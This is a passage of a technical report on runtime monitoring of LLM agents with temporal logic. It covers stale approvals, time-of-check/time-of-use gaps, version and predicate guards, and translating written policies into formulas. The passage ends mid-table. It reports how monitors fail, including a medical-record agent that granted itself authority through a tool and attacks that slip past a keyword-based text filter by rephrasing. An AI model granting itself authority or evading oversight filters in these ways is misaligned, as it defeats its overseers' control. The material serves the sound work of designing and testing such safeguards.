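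These tests confirm that the formulas mean what their designers intended and that MonPoly evaluates them correctly. They don't show how often real agents act on expired consent.

### The gap between check and use

A formula can be true when a gate evaluates it and false when the payment goes through. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. In the classic case, a program checks a file's permissions, and another program swaps the file for a different one before the first program opens it.

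Language models lengthen the gap between a check and the action that depends on it. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) describes how an agent operating a web browser needs seconds or more of model computation after reading a page to choose its next action. If the page changes in the meantime, the browser applies the action to the changed page. Browsers treat the agent like any other source of clicks and keystrokes, and give it no way to combine the check and the action in one indivisible step. *Atomicity for Agents* proposes checking again for relevant changes immediately before acting, which shortens the gap but does not close it.

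This problem has occurred in deployed products. Santos-Grueiro examined 17 security advisories for flaws, since fixed, in three agent products. In five of them, the approval had been adequate but stayed in force after the facts behind it changed, for example when somebody rewrote the approved script before it ran. In the other 12, the approval had never covered the action that the agent carried out.

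*Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes a case with two sessions of a coding agent. One session queued a change to a file and waited for approval, while the other got its own approval and saved a newer version. When the first session's approval came through, the system confirmed who was writing, where, and with what permission, but didn't compare file versions, so the old change overwrote the newer work. Nobody had revoked the approval, so a rule about revocation would not have helped. In separate controlled tests, tying each approval to a file version blocked all 160 conflicting overwrites.

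Checking for both revocation and change can still go wrong if the checks are independent. Suppose a supervisor approves a payment to B and B's bank details then change. The supervisor approves the payment again on the basis of the new details, but withdraws this second approval. There is now one approval that nobody has revoked and one that matches the current details, but they are different approvals. A gate that asks separately whether an unrevoked approval exists and whether an up-to-date approval exists will allow the payment. Santos-Grueiro calls this evidence pooling. In MFOTL, a variable for the approval prevents it:

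> always (pay(p) → for some approval a: ((not revoked(a) and not changed(p)) since approve(a, p)))

The first approval fails because of the change and the second because of the revocation, so the formula rejects the payment.

The evidence suggests that even capable agents often don't check again when it matters. Santos-Grueiro gave five models tasks in which an approval or a related fact changed partway through, with the authorisation rule stated in the prompt. When nothing alerted them to the change, all five mostly completed the task without valid authority, even when they had a tool that would have revealed the change. A timely notice prevented nearly all of these actions for three of the models and fewer for the other two.

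Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, studied agents that inherit notes from earlier work and can check only two of six against their sources. One note said that a discount had failed and must not be used again, but a newer record had withdrawn that restriction. In the main experiment, six models checked the source of this note in about one run in five. When the restriction was out of date, they followed it in 77% of runs. When the experimenter used one of the two checks on this note, decisions that matched the current record rose from 34 of 150 to 145 of 150. The models used the newer information well once they had it, so their failure was in choosing what to check, a choice that a rule enforced by a gate takes away from the agent.

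A verification can also become invalid between the gate's verdict and the moment the call takes effect. Santos-Grueiro therefore puts the final check inside the service that makes the change, in the same indivisible operation. If the payment service belongs to another company, the agent's operator may be unable to do this and has to keep the delay short instead.

### When the clock starts

The age of a verification should be counted from when the agent observed the fact, not from when someone approved the action. Suppose the agent looks up B at 09:10 and a reviewer studies the result until 09:30, then approves it. At 09:41, the approval is 11 minutes old but the information behind it is 31 minutes old, so `once[0, 30 min] approve(B)` is true and `once[0, 30 min] lookup(B)` is false. A clock that starts at the approval leaves out the review time, which the limit should cover because the information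 gets older during the review.

*Approved Too Late* (Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik, 2026) uses the same definition of age. It studies systems that continually adjust themselves, such as a sensor network that changes its radio settings in response to interference. A language model approves each adjustment before it takes effect, and the network keeps changing while the model works. If the approval takes two seconds and the system updates every quarter of a second, the approved adjustment arrives eight steps late.

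They measured the effect in five simulated systems. One was the sensor network, and the others managed cloud resources, repaired an online marketplace, switched between image-recognition models and assigned computing jobs. A fixed program judged whether each proposed action was acceptable at the time of the check, then judged the same action against the conditions recorded some steps later. After eight steps, between 5.3% and 48.4% of the verdicts had changed, depending on the system. These figures include actions that had become acceptable as well as actions that no longer were.

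The share of verdicts that changed depended on the environment as well as on the age of the verification. In the marketplace, it rose from 16.5% after one step to 32.7% after eight. In the sensor network, it was already close to 48% after one step and stayed about the same after that. Limiting a verification's age to, say, five steps would have made little difference there, because most of the change happened in the first step.

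### Estimating a validity horizon

Shraga and colleagues propose giving each approval its own expiry, based on how close the system is to a limit and how fast it has been moving. Let z be the current value of some quantity and θ the highest acceptable value. The margin is m = θ − z. The recent drift v is a running average of the size of each step's change:

> v = 0.1 × |current value − previous value| + 0.9 × (previous v)

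The estimated horizon, in steps, is the margin divided by the drift:

> δ = min(δ_max, max(m, 0) / max(v, ε))

The cap δ_max and the small positive number ε keep the horizon finite when a quantity happens not to be changing. The gate allows an approved action if the margin is positive and the observation's age is at most δ rounded down. Otherwise, it runs a fallback action.

In the sensor network, the limit on packet loss, the share of messages that get lost, is 0.10. Suppose packet loss is 0.06 and has been changing by about 0.01 a step. The margin is 0.04, so the horizon is 0.04 / 0.01 = 4 steps. An approval goes through if it arrives after three steps, but not if it arrives after eight.

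The reasoning is not a proof, because v is an average of past changes and sets no bound on future ones. A single jump of 0.05 would take packet loss to 0.11 and invalidate the approval after one step. The reasoning would be a proof if packet loss could change by at most 0.01 per step, since four steps could then add at most 0.04, which would not take it past the limit.

The average also reacts slowly. Suppose packet loss instead drops by 0.05, from 0.06 to 0.01. The drift estimate rises only to 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.014. The margin is now 0.09, so the horizon is 0.09 / 0.014, or about 6.4 steps. The approval now lasts longer than before, even though packet loss just changed by 0.05 in one step and two upward jumps of that size would cross the limit.

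The method nevertheless worked well in the simulations. Shraga and colleagues counted how often an action that was acceptable when checked had become unacceptable eight steps later. Depending on the system, this happened to 3.4% to 24.7% of the approved actions without the horizon and 0% to 1.8% with it.

A gate can also reduce expired approvals by refusing almost everything, so the reduction should be reported alongside its effect on performance. That effect is reported only for the sensor network, where the horizon rule eliminated expired approvals without lowering the average reward of −960. A fixed deadline for all approvals reduced the reward to −1200. This supports adaptive limits, but the evidence comes from one system and one delay.

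The fixed program, not a language model, gave the approvals in this experiment, so the test measures ageing separately from mistakes in judgement. In a separate test on the sensor network, between 11.5% and 36.8% of the actions that four language models approved were unacceptable eight steps later, including some that had been unacceptable from the start.

The horizon also applies only to numbers that drift towards a limit, such as packet loss and, to some extent, an account balance. B's bank details either stay the same or change, and no margin shrinks beforehand. For facts like these, a gate has to rely on a fixed time limit, a record of changes, or another check.

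### Deciding which changes matter

"Unchanged since verification" leaves open what counts as a change. A new phone number for B changes B's record in the supplier database but doesn't make the payment less safe. A broad definition of changed(p) leads to false blocks, and a narrow one may miss a dangerous change.

Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured this trade-off with a test called ShiftGuard. It covers sixteen operations on computing infrastructure, such as restarting a job, deleting a file or granting someone access. In each case, another user changes something after the agent reads the data and before it acts. Only some of these changes make the action unsafe. The researchers replayed the same proposed actions under different guards, which decide just before the agent's change is written whether to let it go ahead.

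One operation promotes a data snapshot for general use. The agent has read that the snapshot passed validation and that its record is at version 17. The guards respond to three possible changes as follows:

| Change before the agent acts | Global-epoch guard | Version guard | Predicate guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation now fails; record moves to version 18 | blocks | blocks | blocks |
| Audit field updated; record moves to version 18 | blocks | blocks | allows |
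| Note added elsewhere; record stays at version 17 | blocks | allows | allows |

The global-epoch guard blocks the action if anything in the system has changed since the verification. The version guard blocks it if the record itself has changed. The predicate guard retests the conditions for the action whatever has changed, in this case whether the snapshot is still valid, permitted, undamaged and not yet promoted.

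In tests on a real database, all three guards prevented every unsafe write that their designers had planned for. But when the intervening change was harmless, the global-epoch guard still blocked 100% of the actions and the version guard 80%, while the predicate guard blocked none. The 80% depends on the mix of changes the experimenters chose, so it is not an estimate for a working system.

A guard must also make its check part of the write. Zheng and colleagues tested a program that read and checked the record, then wrote to it unconditionally. When they changed the record between the check and the write, the program made unsafe writes in 45.5% of cases, the same as with no check. When other users' changes arrived at random times, the rate was at most 0.2%, because few changes fell in such a short gap. The higher rate matters if an attacker can choose the timing, while the lower rate is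 a better guide to how often this happens by chance.

The version guard compares the record's current version with the version that the agent read. This creates a weakness specific to language models, because some models misstate the version they read. When the guard took that number from the model's own proposal, 4.9% of all decisions led to unsafe writes. When the surrounding software had stored the number at the time of reading, none did. Phi-4-mini, a small model, misstated the version in 43.7% of its proposals. If another user's change happened to bring the record to the misstated version, the guard let the write through. For the same reason, a monitor should take the timestamp of a lookup in a trace from the system that performed it, not from the agent's account of the run.

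The predicate guard looks best in these results, but it tests only the conditions someone has written down. Zheng and colleagues added five dangers that their conditions did not cover, such as an expired approval or a file that another job had started to use. The predicate guard let all five through. The two cruder guards stopped three, because those changes touched the record in question. The other two, the newly used file and an exhausted quota, got past every guard because the relevant information was stored in a different table and neither the record's version nor the global counter changed.

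The missing condition was a check for other jobs using the file. With it, the guard caught a use that was already in the database but missed one that was being saved at the same moment as the deletion. The unsafe deletions stopped only when saving a use and deleting the file had to take the same lock.

The guard's report after a block also affects whether agents try the unsafe action again. They did so in 48.2% of cases when the guard reported only that the version had changed and let them read a possibly outdated copy, compared with 1.6% when it named the failed condition and gave the current value.

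Where a condition has a current value, rechecking it at the moment of action is better than a temporal rule about changes. For bank details, the payment service could compare the account number with the supplier database when it makes the payment, and the age of the lookup would no longer matter. But some verification steps have no current value to read. A supervisor's approval or a customer's confirmation is an event, and asking again takes a person's time. These steps need a temporal rule because only the trace shows whether something has since happened that should cancel the approval or confirmation.

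### Old evidence in messages and memory

Agents also pass verifications on to each other. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a message format in which an agent that reports "the tests passed" must attach records from a log that it cannot edit. In a test with 712 false messages, the receiving program accepted ten, all of which relied on stale evidence. In five, a test suite had passed and then failed after a change to the code, and the sender cited the earlier pass. In the other five, the agent had written a file twice and cited the first version. The attached records were genuine, but like the "once" operator in temporal logic, they prove only that an event happened at some point in the past.

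Ghosh recommends further checks for a receiver that depends on the current state. The receiver can set a maximum age for the evidence, measured from the oldest attached record because a sender can always add newer ones. If it knows when the code last changed, it can refuse any older evidence. If it already holds a file, it can compute the file's digest, a short fingerprint of the contents, and compare that with the digest in the message. This is the only one of the three checks that completely rules out a later change.

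*EA-Graph* (Hsu, Chi and Everett, 2026) applies a similar idea to the notes that coding agents keep between sessions. The system stores the strength of the evidence for each claim separately from its freshness. It withholds any answer that depends on a stale fact, however strong the original evidence was. It finds stale facts by comparing digests of the content, so it works even if nobody logged the change. If it detects a change but the new content is unavailable, it marks the claim as unprovable.

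The digests cover individual values and pieces of code, not whole files, to avoid the false alarms that the version guard produced in ShiftGuard. Hsu and colleagues generated test software projects with 96 verified behaviours each. After an update that affected only about 17 of those behaviours, tracking changes by file would have marked about 88 as possibly no longer valid.

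## What the formulas cannot say

Even a complete log of an agent's run, with correct timestamps, is not enough to check some rules. LTL cannot express some of these rules. Others are easy to write as formulas but depend on facts the trace doesn't record, such as whether the agent considered what it looked up. A richer logic helps with the first kind but not the second.

### Counting in cycles

Suppose the payment agent has a toggle tool that freezes all payments on the first call, unfreezes them on the next, and so on. The agent must not pay while payments are frozen, so it may pay only after an even number of toggles.

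LTL can express counts up to a fixed number by nesting "next eventually", but it cannot express whether a count is odd or even in general. For every formula, there is some number N beyond which adding one more toggle to an unbroken series of toggles never changes the formula's truth value, whereas every toggle changes whether the agent may pay. Adding past operators does not remove this limit. *On the Expressiveness of State Space Models via Temporal Logics* (2026) notes that LTL with past operators on finite traces can express exactly what star-free expressions can, which are regular expressions written without the operator for unlimited repetition.

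De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces*, use linear dynamic logic (LDL), which allows full regular expressions inside formulas. In LDL, [E] X means that X is true after every opening stretch of the run that matches E. If "other" stands for any event except a toggle, and an asterisk for any number of repetitions, the rule is:

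> `[other* toggle other* (toggle other* toggle other*)*] (not pay or end)`

The expression in square brackets matches every stretch with an odd number of toggles, and "end" covers the case where the run stops there. Checking such formulas has the same computational complexity as checking LTL on finite traces.

Often it is simpler to improve the log. If each toggle records whether payments are now frozen or unfrozen, plain LTL is enough:

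> always (pay → not (not unfrozen since frozen))

Some rules only appear to need this kind of counting. For example, "audit every tenth payment" does not need it if audits happen at no other time, because the count can restart at each audit.

### Nested steps

Suppose the agent can begin one database transaction inside another and must commit every transaction before it calls done. A run with two begins and two commits is acceptable, as is one with fifty of each.

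No finite automaton can check, for every nesting depth, that each begun transaction is committed before done. An automaton with ten states must reach the same state for at least two of the eleven counts of begins from zero to ten, say three and five. It behaves the same way from then on, so if it accepts three commits followed by done after three begins, it also accepts them after five, when two transactions are still open. LDL has the same limit, because its formulas also translate into finite automata.

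In the simple case, the monitor can use a counter that adds one at each begin and subtracts one at each commit. The total must never be negative and must be zero at done. *On the Expressiveness of State Space Models via Temporal Logics* confirms that adding weighted counts to the logic takes it beyond regular expressions only if some of the weights are negative. If the agent must close different kinds of step in the reverse of the order it opened them, the monitor needs a stack. The temporal logic CaRet, designed for nested procedure calls and returns, can express such rules.

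Identifiers in the log help here too. If each begin and commit names its transaction, a first-order formula can express the nesting:

> for all transactions x and y: always ((begin(y) and (not commit(x) since begin(x))) → (not commit(x) until commit(y)))

If transaction y begins while transaction x is open, y must commit before x. When x and y are the same transaction, the formula only requires that it eventually commit. The monitor has to store every open transaction, so its memory use grows with the nesting depth.

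### Rules about several runs

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheduling assistant that may share when its user is free or busy but not why. Suppose it offers Tuesday when the user's Monday appointment is an ordinary meeting, and Thursday when the appointment is a confidential job interview. Both slots are free in both cases, so each offer is acceptable by itself. But the choice of day reveals something about the appointment.

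This rule is a form of non-interference, which requires that secret information has no influence on what outsiders can observe. It compares runs:

> for all runs r and s: if the free/busy calendar is the same in r and s, the assistant offers the same slots in r and s

Rules of this kind are called hyperproperties. *Checking Satisfiability of Hyperproperties using First-Order Logic* (2025) explains that HyperLTL extends LTL with explicit quantification over traces and can express versions of non-interference.

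Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor which reads one run at a time and never raises a false alarm detects no violations of this rule. Any run could come from an assistant that always produces exactly that run. Such an assistant complies, because it has no second run that differs. An alarm on its run would be false, so the monitor can never raise one.

A monitor can prevent more violations if false alarms are acceptable. For example, it could block every offer once the assistant has read the reason for an appointment, but the assistant would then be nearly useless. The alternative is to compare runs, but none of the six guardrails that Pandey and colleagues surveyed can do this. They also asked nine language models to judge a pair of runs that broke such a rule. The models approved almost every action when shown one at a time, but flagged the violation when shown both runs together.

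A language model may offer different slots by chance, so comparing one pair of runs gives only weak evidence. A tester needs many runs with each calendar to estimate whether the reason makes a difference. In ordinary use, the second run may not exist. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa, 2025) addresses this problem by letting the monitor compare observed traces with traces that it constructs itself.

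### What an event in the log proves

The remaining limits concern the record. The event lookup(B) proves only that the agent called a tool. The call may have failed, and even a successful call doesn't prove that the agent used the answer or that the check was adequate.

Conditioning the obligation on the result recovers a good deal. Let found(p, a) be true when a lookup of payee p returns account a, and let pay(p, a) be a payment to p at that account:

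> for every payee p and account a: always (pay(p, a) → once found(p, a))

This formula rejects a payment if the lookup failed or returned a different account. It doesn't show that the agent took the account number from the lookup, since the agent might have copied a matching number from an invoice. For this rule the difference hardly matters, because the money goes to the account on file either way.

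The gap between performing a check and using its result matters more when the action doesn't have to repeat anything from the check. Suppose the agent must read a contract before approving an invoice. The trace can show that a tool returned the contract's text, but the approval looks the same whether the agent compared the terms or ignored them. An engineer could require the approval to quote the payment terms and check the quotation against the text. This would show that the agent found the right clause, but not that it applied the clause correctly. Similarly, passing all of a program's tests gives little assurance if the only test is trivial.

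A record may also omit who performed an action. In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, an agent needed authority to release a medical record. One of its tools granted authority, so the agent authorized itself and released the record, which satisfied the temporal formula. The researchers fixed this by logging who issued each authority and ignoring any issued by the agent. A rule about approval needs the same condition, or the agent can approve its own payments.

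Motives are harder to infer. The same study considers an aircraft that carries ammunition under a protective medical marking. Whether this is perfidy, a war crime, depends on intent, which the monitor cannot establish. The study's rule therefore forbids the flight based only on observable facts. This is enough for most procedures. For example, a payer wants to prevent unverified payments whatever the agent's reason for making them.

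### Vacuous compliance in a repository experiment

A run without payments satisfies both payment rules because the agent never does the thing that triggers the obligation. Such vacuous compliance can be the right behaviour, for instance when no invoice is genuine, or it can be a way of avoiding work, which training may encourage. Both rules evaluate to true in either case.

A duty such as "eventually pay or report a problem" rules out an agent that does nothing, but an agent could still satisfy it by reporting a problem every time. The formula then needs a condition for when a report is justified, and the trace may not contain the facts needed to check that condition.

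Elkoussy and Perez found vacuous compliance when they tested three language models on questions about code. They wrote ten questions about each of 16 Python repositories, asking which file defines a particular function or class. The models answered using one tool that lists directories and another that reads files. The default prompt instructed them to consult the source code. A stricter one instructed them to state only what they had read, and to reply "I don't know" if they could not find the answer. The experiment produced 1,917 valid traces.

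The formula required every file path, function or other identifier in the final answer to appear in the output of the file-reading tool. Answers that met this requirement counted as grounded. Elkoussy and Perez scored correctness separately. Rounded to whole percentages, the results were:

| Model and prompt | All correct answers | All grounded answers | Answers both correct and grounded |
|---|---|---|---|
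| Qwen3.5-9B, default | 11% | 52% | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, strict | 8% | 55% | 4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, default | 50% | none | none |
| Qwen3.5-397B, strict | 60% | 4% | under 1% |
| Gemma-4-31B, default | 49% | 2% | none |
| Gemma-4-31B, strict | 48% | 13% | 3% |

Under the default prompt, the two larger models were right about half the time, but none of their correct answers was grounded. Elkoussy and Perez take this as a sign that the models answered from memory, which is plausible, but the formula cannot establish it. Directory listings don't count as evidence, so an answer was also ungrounded if the agent saw the right path in a listing and named it without opening the file. A single unsupported name was enough to fail a long answer. In one run, an answer failed even though 53 of its 76 names had support.

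If the models were relying on memory, they should have done better on well-known repositories. The results don't settle this, because the study's main text and appendix conflict. In the main text, correctness fell from 52% to 24% as repositories became less popular, but the appendix gives 52% for the least popular group and 24% for the most popular.

Grounded answers could also be wrong. The smallest model often opened a file and then named it as the answer, although the function was elsewhere. This satisfied the formula because the path had appeared in a tool output. As in the contract example, the formula covers whether an event occurred, but not the quality of the check.

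The strict prompt increased the share of grounded answers for all three models, but many of these were refusals, which satisfied the formula vacuously. Refusals made up 16.0% of grounded answers for Qwen3.5-9B, 71.4% for Gemma-4-31B and 91.7% for Qwen3.5-397B.

These refusals followed the prompt, and "I don't know" is better than a guess. But counting them as grounded answers misrepresents what changed. Under the strict prompt, Qwen3.5-397B read about seven more files per run and its correctness rose by ten percentage points, but almost all of the additional correct answers were still ungrounded. Listing refusals separately would show both effects.

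Elkoussy and Perez also asked another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to judge whether each trace supported the answer. The model accepted 6.4% of the answers and the formula accepted 20.9%. They agreed on 77.6% of traces, but because both rejected most answers, they would have agreed on about 75% even if each had accepted answers at random at those rates. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was only 0.09.

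Elkoussy and Perez's figures do not fit their conclusion that the judge treats grounding as necessary but not sufficient. The formula accepted 20.9% of answers and the judge accepted 6.4%. If the judge had accepted only grounded answers, the two would have disagreed on 14.5% of traces (20.9% − 6.4%), but they disagreed on 22.4%. The judge therefore accepted, and the formula rejected, about 4% of all answers, which is more than half of those the judge accepted. One possible reason is that the judge's instructions allowed evidence from any tool, including directory listings.

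The formula is still useful because it takes almost no compute to run, gives the same verdict every time and lists the unsupported names. But it tests only whether names appeared in files the agent read, not whether the evidence supports the answer.

### What the agent owes after a breach

Once the agent has paid someone without a lookup, the prerequisite is violated for the rest of the run. The verdict is the same whether the agent recalls the payment a minute later or pays five more people without a lookup. A real policy usually specifies what the agent should do next, such as recall the payment and inform a supervisor.

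Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, treats such rules explicitly. It calls them contrary-to-duty obligations, meaning obligations that take effect when someone has broken another one. Temporal logic has no separate notion of obligation, but an engineer can write the repair as a further formula:

> for every payee p: always ((pay(p) and not once lookup(p)) → eventually recall(p))

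The original prerequisite should stay in force alongside this formula. If the agent pays C without a lookup and then recalls the payment, it violates the prerequisite but satisfies the repair duty. An auditor can then distinguish this run from one in which the agent did nothing about its mistake. If the two rules were joined with "or", paying first and recalling later would count as full compliance.

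De Giacomo and colleagues give a general construction for repair rules in LDL, which can describe the state in which another formula is permanently violated. In their example, a customer may collect a ticket or cancel the registration, but not both. A customer who does both must return the ticket. The simplest version of this rule only requires a return somewhere in the run, so a return before the breach would satisfy it. A stricter version uses a regular expression to match the run up to the breach and requires the return after that.

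Duties need more care than prerequisites because a missing receipt becomes a definite breach only when the run ends, which is too late to repair it. A deadline, like the one-hour limit in the previous section, lets the agent notify the accounts team of a late receipt before the run ends.

### Agents without a shared log

So far, this report has assumed a single trace with one order of events. When several agents work at the same time and exchange messages, each knows only its own actions and what it has learned from the messages it has received. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) gives an example from software development. A TestRunner agent tests a proposed code change, a Security agent scans it, and a Committer decides whether to merge it. The TestRunner first reports a pass. A later test fails, but the Committer makes its decision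 before the message about the failure arrives.

A monitor with a central log would see the failure before the merge and report a violation. The Committer could not have known about it. Causal Past Logic therefore evaluates a rule using only the events that could have influenced the decision, either because they happened earlier at the same agent or because a chain of messages connects them to it. Its new operator, written @A, refers to the latest event of agent A that is visible in this way. The test condition for the merge is:

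> @TestRunner.candidate = candidate, and @TestRunner((not failed and not pending) since passed)

The equality binds each pass to a specific version of the code, so a pass for an old version doesn't permit merging a new one. The "since" formula follows the TestRunner's own sequence of events. The Security agent has a matching condition.

Each agent keeps a vector clock, a list of how many of every other agent's events it knows about. Suppose the pass was the TestRunner's fifth event and the failure its eighth. When the Committer decides, its clock has 5 for the TestRunner, and it uses the values stored for that event. The message about the failure carries the number 8, so the Committer replaces the stored values when that message arrives. If an older message numbered 5 arrives later, the Committer keeps the newer values.

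Bollig's machine-checked proof in Lean shows that each agent's monitor computes exactly the truth value the logic defines. For the code-review rule, the monitor took at most 0.07 milliseconds per event and added 1.2 kilobytes to each message. The extra data grows with the number of agents, and in another test it rose from 1.1 kilobytes with two agents to 17 kilobytes with 32 agents.

In the example, the rule allows the merge even though the code is faulty. That is a fair verdict on the Committer, but it doesn't protect the software. If a missed failure would be serious, the procedure must also require the Committer to ask the TestRunner for its current status and wait for the reply.

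### Rules about free text

A temporal formula can require a warning before a payment, but another program has to decide whether a message is a warning. Kekatos and colleagues place rules about the meaning of free text outside structural monitoring. Their monitor can flag a harmful email only because the agent sent an email, regardless of what it says.

*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* adds a semantic component for this purpose. In the medical aircraft case, the agent obtains the protective marking, plans a route across the front line and amends the cargo list. The structured cargo field doesn't change, but the free-text description now mentions ammunition. The temporal component tracks the marking, a spatial component detects the crossing, and the semantic component reads the description. The monitor needs all three facts to refuse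 the crossing.

The spatial component also checks whether one system can reach another through any number of channels, which MFOTL cannot express for networks of every size. One rule needs this check because it forbids opening any data-sharing channel that would let a patient's record reach an unauthorised system, even through several intermediate systems. Engineers could list all the paths through a known network, but the list becomes outdated when the agent opens a new channel. The spatial component instead searches the current network for a path.

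Judgements about text are less certain than judgements about order, so each component returns one of four verdicts: satisfied, presumably satisfied, presumably violated or violated. The overall verdict is the worst of the three components' verdicts. The semantic component can return a definite verdict when a document has an official classification marking, but only a "presumably" verdict when it relies on the wording alone. The operator chooses whether the gate blocks presumed violations or refers them to a person.

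The researchers tested the system on nine attacks they had designed for the medical scenario. With only the temporal component, seven succeeded. With all three components, the gate stopped all nine if it blocked presumed violations, and eight if it blocked only definite ones. When the researchers replaced the semantic component with correct labels supplied in advance, three attacks succeeded. These labels could not cover a summary the agent had not yet written, or show what the text of an amended cargo list meant.

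This supports reading the text during the run, but it is little evidence of how well a program can do so. The semantic component in these tests searched for words from a fixed list, and the researchers acknowledge that an attacker could avoid it by rephrasing. A trained classifier could replace it without changes to the other components, but the classifier's errors would carry over into every rule that depends on what a text means.

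## Translating written procedures into formulas

Suppose an airline's manual tells its agents to "confirm the customer's identity before changing the booking". A first translation takes a minute:

> always (change → once confirm)

This has the same form as the lookup rule for payments. But someone has to decide which events make "change" and "confirm" true, and the sentence leaves much of that unspecified.

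### One sentence, several formulas

An agent could confirm a customer's identity by searching for their email address, or by asking for a date of birth and comparing it with the record. Just writing "I have confirmed your identity" should not count. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a compiler that turns written policies into rules for a gate. The gate takes facts only from tool results and the customer's messages, not from the agent's own claims. Some policies specify how the agent must confirm an identity. For example, the retail policy in τ²-bench requires the agent to find the customer's ID through an email address, or through a name and zip code.

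The check must also concern the right person, because confirming customer A should not let the agent change B's booking. Let verified(c) mean a successful identity check of customer c, and owner(b, c) mean that booking b belongs to c:

> for every booking b: always (change(b) → for some customer c: (owner(b, c) and once verified(c)))

Under this formula, either of two travellers who share a booking can change it alone. If the formula instead required the agent to verify every owner, the agent would have to check both travellers, but it could also make any change to a booking with no recorded owner.

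The sentence is unclear about whether one check covers the whole conversation or only the next change, and about what happens after a failed check. In that case, the formula forbids the change but permits unlimited new attempts, which would help someone guessing dates of birth. The intended rule may have been a limit of three attempts, or a transfer to a human.

These choices can greatly change the measured violation rate. The airline policy in τ²-bench requires the agent to list the details of an update and get an explicit "yes" before making it. If the agent announces two updates and the customer says "yes" once, it is unclear whether the policy allows both. Yu and colleagues scored the same recorded runs of an agent without a gate under both readings. If every update needs its own "yes", 66.3% of the agent's updates broke the policy. If one "yes" covers everything announced, 36.8% did.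 In the retail domain, the figures were 30.8% and 13.6%.

They also compared their hand-written rules with a language model's judgement on a sample of 159 updates. The two disagreed on 77. Of these disagreements, 43 came from different readings of the confirmation clause, 30 from factual mistakes by the model, and three from gaps in the rules. One remained unresolved.

In one run, a customer confirmed a booking, the call failed because of a data-format error, and the agent tried again. The gate blocked the second attempt because the first had used up the customer's confirmation, and the agent transferred the customer to a human. Yu and colleagues defend this because a retry may differ from what the customer approved. A rule that ties the confirmation to the flight, passengers and price would allow a retry of the same booking and still block a different one.

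### Human errors in LTL

People often write the wrong formula even for a short sentence. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) surveyed students on a university logic course and researchers who already knew some LTL. Participants translated sentences about simple systems, such as a panel with three coloured lights. Two groups of students got 47% of the formulas wrong, and the researchers got 28% wrong. Participants were better at explaining formulas in English, with error rates between 15% and 24%.

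The most common mistake in the formulas was leaving out "always". Without it, the booking rule applies only to the first event of the run. Any run whose first event isn't a change then satisfies the formula, so a gate using it would allow almost everything and give no sign of a fault.

Half of one student group and nine of the 11 students in another also confused "until" with weak until when explaining formulas. If an engineer writes the booking rule as "not change until verified" with the ordinary "until", the agent must check the customer's identity in every conversation, even if the customer only asks about the baggage allowance.

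Some of the wrong formulas were reasonable readings of the English. "Blue will turn on" can mean that the blue light is on at some point, or that it switches from off to on. Greenman and colleagues put these answers in a separate category. They also note that tools for testing a formula's meaning might have reduced the errors, so engineers who try their formulas on example traces may make fewer mistakes.

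### Linking phrases to events

Language models can do the translation instead. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three steps. Lifting replaces the phrases that refer to events with placeholders, so the booking sentence becomes "prop_1 before prop_2". Translation writes the formula for that pattern. Grounding links each placeholder to something the system can recognise, such as a successful call to a particular tool.

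The VLTL-Bench benchmark scores lifting, grounding and translation separately on instructions for a warehouse, a search-and-rescue robot and traffic lights. In the warehouse set, for example, grounding must turn "look for the glass for alcoholic beverage" into `search(wine_glass)`. Given correctly lifted sentences, a specialised system called NL2TL wrote the right formula pattern every time. With lifting and grounding included, it was right in 46% of warehouse cases, 54% of rescue cases and 60% of traffic cases. Grounding was the weak step, and even the best language model tested linked only 34% of the warehouse phrases correctly.

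The test used old, small language models, the newest being GPT-4.1 mini, and its sentences came from only 43 templates, so the percentages are weak evidence of how well current models perform. But the results show that a formula can have the right logical structure and still refer to the wrong events.

*GinSign*, a follow-up by English, Walker and colleagues (2025), trains a small model for grounding. The model first chooses the action and then considers only objects of the type that the action accepts. This raised the share of fully correct formulas to between 93% and 98%. For actions withheld from training, the model chose correctly in 83% to 93% of cases, so new tools would probably cause more errors. The method also doesn't handle time limits or variables, which many rules for agents need. Agent rules are easier in one respect, though. The booking in the formula above is a variable that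 the trace fills in later, so the translator has to identify the right tool and argument but not a particular booking.

### MENTOR's translation loop

MENTOR translates whole manuals. Three language-model agents and one ordinary program share the work:

1. The translator reads the manual and the tool descriptions, and writes temporal formulas and constraints on arguments.
2. The evaluator writes test traces based on the manual, including the tools' results, and labels each trace as compliant or non-compliant.
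3. The program, a deterministic checker, evaluates the formulas on these traces and reports every verdict that differs from the label.
4. The translator revises the formula or contests the label with an explanation based on the manual. The evaluator reviews contested labels.
5. The orchestrator coordinates the revisions and settles any remaining disputes by consulting the manual.

The loop ends when the formulas agree with all the labels or when it reaches a fixed number of rounds.

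Suppose the translator starts with the first version of the booking rule, which doesn't mention customers. The evaluator writes a trace in which the agent verifies customer A and then changes customer B's booking, and labels it non-compliant. The formula accepts the trace, so the checker reports a conflict, and the translator adds the booking's owner to the formula.

Agreement shows that the formulas give the expected verdicts on the test traces, but it can't distinguish formulas that differ only on other traces. For example, "one check per conversation" and "a new check for each change" give the same verdict on every trace with a single change, so if the evaluator never writes a trace with two changes, the loop may settle on either formula. The agents can also share a misreading, especially since Anand and colleagues used one model, Claude Opus 5, for the loop in their main experiments.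 They describe agreement as some evidence of consistency with the manual, not as proof.

Other models also wrote the formulas, and three agents ran under the resulting gates. The table shows the chance that an agent succeeds in all three attempts at a task for one set of workplace procedures, called Operations.

| Model that wrote the formulas | Llama 3.1 as agent | Qwen3 as agent | Gemma 4 as agent |
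|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 47% | 68% | 79% |
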